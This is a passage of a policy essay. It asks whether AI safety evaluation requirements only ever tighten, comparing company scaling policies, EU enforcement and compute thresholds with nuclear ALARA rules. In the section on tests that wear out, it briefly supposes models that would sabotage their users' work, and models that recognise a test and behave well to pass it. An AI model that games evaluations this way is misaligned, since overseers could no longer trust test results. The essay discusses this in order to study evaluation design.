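The next table counts the entries above, leaving out temporary halts and proposals.

| Requirements | Tighter | Looser | Merely different |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Voluntary* | | | |
| Anthropic's policy, versions 2.0 to 3.4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both companies' practices after July 2026 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| *Legal* | | | |
| New laws, orders and codes | 5 | 0 | 1 |
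| Changes to existing ones | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The record shows that AI evaluation requirements sometimes loosen, but it can't establish how strongly they lean in either direction. Seventeen of the changes to Anthropic's policy had a clear direction. If each had been equally likely to tighten or loosen the policy, there would still be about a 31% chance of ten or more loosenings. Splitting one change in two or merging two minor ones would alter the totals, and leaving out version 3.4 would reduce them to six tightenings and seven loosenings.

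Simple counts also give the same weight to dropping the pledge to pause as to letting a report omit the last 30 days. The pledge limited what Anthropic could build, so dropping it probably matters more than several of the tightenings combined.

Only about three of Anthropic's ten loosenings, those on self-replication, copying and insiders, were made mainly because the company judged that a danger was smaller than it had assumed or that existing models did not yet pose it. Most of the others concerned the difficulty of testing, the handling of reports or the behaviour of rivals. Loosening a rule because it is hard to follow shows that the rule can change, but not that it changes appropriately with the evidence.

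All seven tightenings after July 2026 came from two companies within about five months, in response to closely related incidents or growing concern about the same dangers, so they are closer to one observation than to seven. They fit Hanson's claim that people tighten rules after a disaster, but nobody can know yet whether the companies will keep the new precautions through several years without incidents. The legal record is even shorter, and the EU AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all include duties that had not taken effect by the end of November 2026.

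## Whether AI evaluation requirements would tighten without relaxing

Three years of changes are too few to show whether AI evaluation requirements tighten without relaxing, but we can ask whether the pressures that tightened ALARA also affect the people who test AI models. The argument that they do has four premises: no test can prove a model safe, people blame evaluators more for missing a danger than for causing a delay, every incident leads to new tests, and hardly anyone withdraws a test. All four are partly true, but AI developers also face pressures to loosen their requirements that nuclear regulators mostly don't face.

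### No test proves a model safe

Suppose a model behaves dangerously in a fraction *p* of situations. If testers try *n* random situations and see nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 3 ÷ *n*:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

After 1,000 clean trials, the model might still misbehave in 0.3% of cases, or 3,000 times in a million uses. Getting that figure below one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials, assuming the tests sample the situations the model will meet in use. Testers therefore always have some reason to run another test, just as more shielding always brings some benefit under the linear model of radiation risk.

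A developer may be unable to show whether a risk is low or high. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its newest model posed little risk of helping people build weapons. Nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Precautions adopted because a danger can't be ruled out may never be lifted if lifting them requires ruling it out.

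However, nobody has to demand proof that a model is safe. Tests can come close to proving this for a weak model, since a model that can't write a working program can't break into a well-protected computer. This kind of reassurance becomes harder to get as models improve, so more capable models need more testing even without a ratchet in the standards. Uncertainty doesn't justify every possible test, just as the linear model of radiation risk doesn't justify every possible shield.

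### Blame for misses and the cost of delay

Government evaluators of AI have the same reason to be cautious as nuclear regulators. They can expect an inquiry if they clear a model that criminals later use in an attack, but if they hold back a useful model for a month, they probably won't hear from the people it would have helped.

But much of the testing takes place inside the companies that build the models, where everyone notices a delay. NRC officials, by contrast, don't lose money when a reactor opens late. If a new model would bring in $10 million a day, a test that postpones its release by a month costs the company $300 million in revenue, and a rival may permanently take some of its customers.

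This can affect the results as well as the number of tests. According to GovAI, Anthropic revised its policy in 2026 partly because the old version discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since a declaration could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) raises a similar concern about numerical limits on risk. A company that must stay under a limit will want a low estimate, and the estimates are subjective enough to let it produce one.

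Governments compete too. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the European Union to raise the computing threshold for its strictest duties to ease the burden on local companies. This pressure has had mixed results. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses but left those for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review.

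### Incidents and growing capability

OpenAI and Anthropic both added precautions after the July 2026 incidents, and neither has said how long a period without incidents would justify removing them. But the incidents revealed real weaknesses, and the models involved could do things that earlier ones could not. If a hazard only grows, a rule that follows the evidence perfectly will only tighten, so its history will look the same as that of a rule that cannot relax.

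Telling the two apart would require a danger that shrinks while models improve. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies setting capability thresholds mostly consider whether an ability *could* cause great harm, not how likely it is to do so. The likelihood also depends on who can use the model and how well society defends itself. Suppose every company that makes DNA to order began screening its customers effectively, making instructions for a dangerous virus much less useful to a terrorist. The same level of biological knowledge in a model would then carry less risk. If developers kept the old threshold, but would have lowered it had screening got worse, that would be a ratchet.

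### Tests that wear out

The weakest premise is that hardly anyone withdraws a test. An AI test can stop working within months, whereas a lead shield blocks as much radiation in its twentieth year as in its first.

A test can become less useful as models improve. Failing a test of basic hacking is good evidence that a model can't carry out a serious attack. Once models pass easily, the test no longer provides that evidence, and the developer must either find a harder test or assume that the model is dangerous and add safeguards. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Suppose a test catches 80% of models that would sabotage their users' work. If later models recognise the test three times out of four and then behave well, it catches only 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%.

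Developers have already dropped some tests, as Anthropic did when it revised its policy in 2024. A law that named a test could keep it in use much longer. If the test had become unreliable, keeping it might be worse than having no test, because people would still trust clean results.

### Four differences from radiation

Radiation protection has a common unit of harm, the rem, but nobody can add a model's score on a hacking test to its score on a biology test. Koessler and colleagues suggest expressing different AI risks in expected deaths or dollars, partly because separate capability thresholds may demand far more safety in one area than another. They describe how American regulators once limited the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast during a rocket launch to 30 in a million each, then replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 in a million. This simplified licensing and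 left the total permitted risk almost unchanged. An AI regulator who wanted to merge three overlapping requirements would find it hard to show that people were just as safe afterwards.

A rem of radiation also does the same damage today as it did in 1976, though scientists may revise their estimates of that damage. By contrast, *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If only three companies could create a particular danger this year, thirty may be able to next year. Old test results therefore become a poor guide to whether a requirement is too strict or too lenient.

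A third difference is the baseline. A nuclear plant's operator can measure natural radiation and calculate what the plant adds. Koessler and colleagues point out that for AI, it is often unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI systems, and if so, whose. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack on a power grid is 1% without AI, 1.4% with the models that rivals already offer, and 1.5% once a company releases its own. The company's model appears to add only 0.1 percentage points if the baseline includes the rivals' models, but AI as a whole has added 0.5. If five companies each added 0.1 points, each could accurately call its own contribution small, even though together they had raised the risk by half.

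If the baseline could also include models that companies expect their rivals to release, each company might behave recklessly because it expected the others to. The requirement would then loosen as the industry became more dangerous, instead of only tightening.

Finally, the NRC can refuse to license a reactor, so applicants take even its staff's suggestions seriously. AI regulators have less power. In the EU, developers don't need a licence before they release a model. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use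 Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about independent evaluations. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

AI regulation could develop the way Devanney says nuclear licensing did if officials' informal requests began to determine whether a company could sell its model. This is most likely to happen in the EU, but the EU's powers in this area are only a few months old.

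### Three tests and their price

A price-based stopping point for AI tests would need an estimate of the harm each test prevents. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new model has a flaw that would let criminals misuse it. The developer can run an automated quiz, then hire experts to attack the model, and then run a month-long trial. Each one catches a fixed share of the flaws that the earlier ones missed, and catching a flaw prevents all the harm it would have caused. A test is worth its cost if the harm from an undetected flaw is greater than:

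*break-even harm = cost of test ÷ (chance that an undetected flaw remains × share the test catches)*

For the quiz, this is $100,000 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6), or about $8.3 million. The table gives the results for all three, using invented costs and detection rates. In the last column, models have learned to pass the quiz, which now catches only 5% of flaws.

| Test | Cost | Share of remaining flaws caught | Break-even harm | Break-even harm once models master the quiz |
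|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated quiz | $100,000 | 60%, later 5% | $8.3 million | $100 million |
| Expert attack | $1 million | 50% | $250 million | $105 million |
| Month-long trial | $5 million | 20% | $6.25 billion | $2.6 billion |

If a flaw would cause $1 billion of harm, the developer should run the quiz and hire the experts but skip the trial. The trial might well find something, but the money would do more good elsewhere.

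The last column shows why counting tests isn't enough. If a flaw would cause $200 million of harm, the expert attack isn't worth its cost while the quiz works well. Once models master the quiz, more flaws get past it and the expert attack becomes worthwhile. A developer following the evidence would then tighten one requirement because another had stopped working. If the flaw would cause $50 million of harm, the developer would drop the quiz and add nothing, because none of the three tests would then be worth its cost.

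False alarms can also change the answer. Suppose the experts wrongly judge 5% of safe models to be unsafe, and each mistake costs the developer $20 million in delay. That adds 0.98 × 0.05 × $20 million, or about $1 million, to the expected cost of the expert attack. The attack's break-even harm in the original case then rises from $250 million to about $495 million.

All these calculations depend on how much harm a flaw would cause. People dispute the risk coefficient behind the NRC's value for a person-rem, but they can draw on studies of hundreds of thousands of workers. For AI, Koessler and colleagues call the lack of reliable estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds. Past incidents provide little data, so estimates rely on models and expert judgment, which handle rare catastrophes badly. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know how people use their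 models, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might want to misuse them.

If credible estimates of the harm range from $100 million to $10 billion, the cost test could justify anything from the quiz alone to all three tests. An official who fears blame will choose the high estimate, and a company in a hurry will choose the low one. Without an agreed estimate, the requirements could therefore keep tightening or keep loosening, depending on who decides.

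Better estimates wouldn't settle what risk people should accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. To decide how much benefit must accompany each expected death, shipping regulators copied the ratio from aviation and measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to society than the developer earns from it.

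Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use rough risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on those thresholds. If the estimates improve, they could inform decisions more directly. This is sensible, but it postpones the problem of when to stop testing. An AI version of ALARA adopted now would rely on the vague word "reasonable" with no price to limit it.

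### How fixed compute thresholds drift

Computing power is much easier to measure than harm, so laws use it to decide which models need testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. But the effect of a fixed threshold changes every year.

As chips improve and companies spend more, models that once needed an exceptional budget become ordinary. If a developer can train a model with 10²⁴ calculations today and its computing power grows fourfold a year, it will be able to pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about 20 months. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass such thresholds. They projected the total computing power available for AI, then divided it among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017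 to 2023.

| Threshold | Public models above it in April 2025 | Forecast by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ calculations | About 30 | 165 (90% interval 103 to 306) |
| 10²⁶ calculations | 2 | 81 (90% interval 45 to 148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model so far | – | 14 to 16 new models a year |

The number of models the law covers will probably differ, because developers won't sell all of them in Europe and some may not count as general-purpose. But the threshold is clearly becoming stricter without any change in wording, as the Delaney clause on food additives did.

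Better training methods have the opposite effect. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ calculations to train will need about a ninth as many after two years, and will fall below the threshold. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would then have to lower the threshold to keep catching dangerous models. That tightening would be justified, since it would only keep the rule aimed at the same danger. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more models while missing some that are as dangerous as those it was meant to catch.

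Developers can also make a model more capable without using more computing power to train it. They can adapt a smaller model or reuse parts of an old one. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold covers the computing power a model uses when it answers questions, although extra thinking time can improve its performance. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

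A threshold tied to the largest model, like the one in the last row of the table, would keep the number of covered models steady. That makes sense if the aim is to watch for unknown dangers in the newest models. But the threshold would also loosen automatically as larger models were trained, whether or not the evidence supported loosening it. If a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations can help someone build a weapon, it would fall outside the rule once a rival trained one with more than 10²⁷, though it would be as dangerous as before.

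The EU's threshold shows that a regulator with the power to revise a number may still leave it unchanged. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief governments on an update. By April 2026 it had not committed to one, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The delay may be ordinary caution, since raising the threshold would exempt some models and lowering it would cover more companies.

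### Fears of restriction and of erosion

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) worry that rules based on computing power will come to cover too many companies, which could discourage innovation and divert officials from the most dangerous systems. They doubt that updating the threshold will solve this, because it is unsettled which computing power should count. For example, regulators would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the few companies that spend the most on AI research. A fixed spending threshold would also become outdated, but regulators could check and adjust it more easily. Their main complaint is that a badly chosen trigger will stay in force after it stops being useful.

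Others think the greater danger is that requirements will erode. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic for abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Outsiders can't rely on promises that a company revises whenever they become hard to keep. *The Closing Window* warns that government controls based on computing power would probably become unworkable if training becomes so efficient that people could build catastrophically dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters.

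Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of Anthropic's new policy, defends the right to revise. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals that don't bind the company. GovAI describes an incentive that gives him a good argument. If admitting that a model is dangerous would stop the company's work, its staff will be under pressure to find that it isn't, and the strict rule will produce worse information.

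That is a reason to correct a bad commitment, but it doesn't show that the company should decide when to do so. Karnofsky and Mowshowitz could both accept a rule that changes when the evidence changes. They disagree about how much to trust a developer's claim that the evidence has changed when the developer would benefit from a looser rule.

As a partial answer, Koessler and colleagues propose deciding what level of risk is acceptable before estimating a particular model's risk, so that a company can't move the limit after seeing the result. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set such limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns of catastrophe and supports much stricter controls, including the ability to pause AI development, but it also recommends letting regulators revise thresholds quickly.

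### Ways to revise requirements in both directions

Expiry dates suit AI tests better than they suit the rare accidents covered by the NRC's Sunset Rule, because a year of new models can show whether a test still works. But a useful test might lapse because a company is busy with a launch or an agency is short of staff. To prevent this, the expiry date should apply to the test and not to the duty to check for the danger. A developer could then replace an old hacking test, but it couldn't stop testing for hacking just because a date had passed.

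A retirement rule would depend on a test's performance instead of its age. Researchers could deliberately build flaws into 20 models and retire any test that caught the flaws in fewer than two of them. A test that catches 60% of flaws would have less than a one in a million chance of failing this check, while one that catches 5% would fail about 74% of the time. The same exercise could justify adding a test that finds flaws the others miss. However, artificial flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so a useless test could still pass. Regulators would also need to keep the flawed models secret, or developers could design tests to catch them.

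*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes using evaluations to adjust compute thresholds. Suppose the smallest model that can carry out a serious cyberattack took 10²⁶ calculations to train. A regulator might set the threshold at a tenth of that and reassess it every six months. The threshold would fall if smaller models became dangerous and rise if better defences made the attack harmless. Bertuzzi reports that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio support letting developers rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold is risky.

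An outdated threshold does less damage if crossing it leads only to a cheap test. Koessler and colleagues recommend using computing power as an initial filter, with capability tests to decide what happens next. Giving all 165 models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast only the $100,000 quiz would cost $16.5 million, compared with about $1 billion for the quiz, the expert attack and the month-long trial.

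Independent review before any loosening would answer the worry about self-interest. It works best when the reviewer can see the evidence and the developer can't switch to a more agreeable reviewer. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate the probability of each step of a possible attack. For a biological weapon, the steps might be having the idea, obtaining the material, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. If one person made all five estimates and halved each to please the company, the estimated overall probability would be 1/32 of its true value. With five assessors, it would be half the true value if only one of them halved their estimate.

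However, requiring a review only for loosening makes standards somewhat harder to relax than to tighten. This is easiest to justify when the change would be hard to reverse. A developer that publishes a model's internal parameters can never get them back, so it should have to obtain a review before skipping a test. If the model runs only on the company's own computers, the company can often restore the test or withdraw the model, and a review soon after the change may be enough. Some harm could still occur before that review, so skipping a test for catastrophic misuse should always require a review first.

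The rule also has to specify what happens if the reviewer never replies. If the old requirement stays in force, an overworked agency will create a ratchet without intending to. If the looser requirement takes effect automatically, companies can weaken their safeguards by submitting more requests than the agency can read. With 36 evaluators in the EU's unit, either could easily happen. A deadline would help only if the agency had enough staff to meet it, or could charge the developer for an outside reviewer chosen by the agency.
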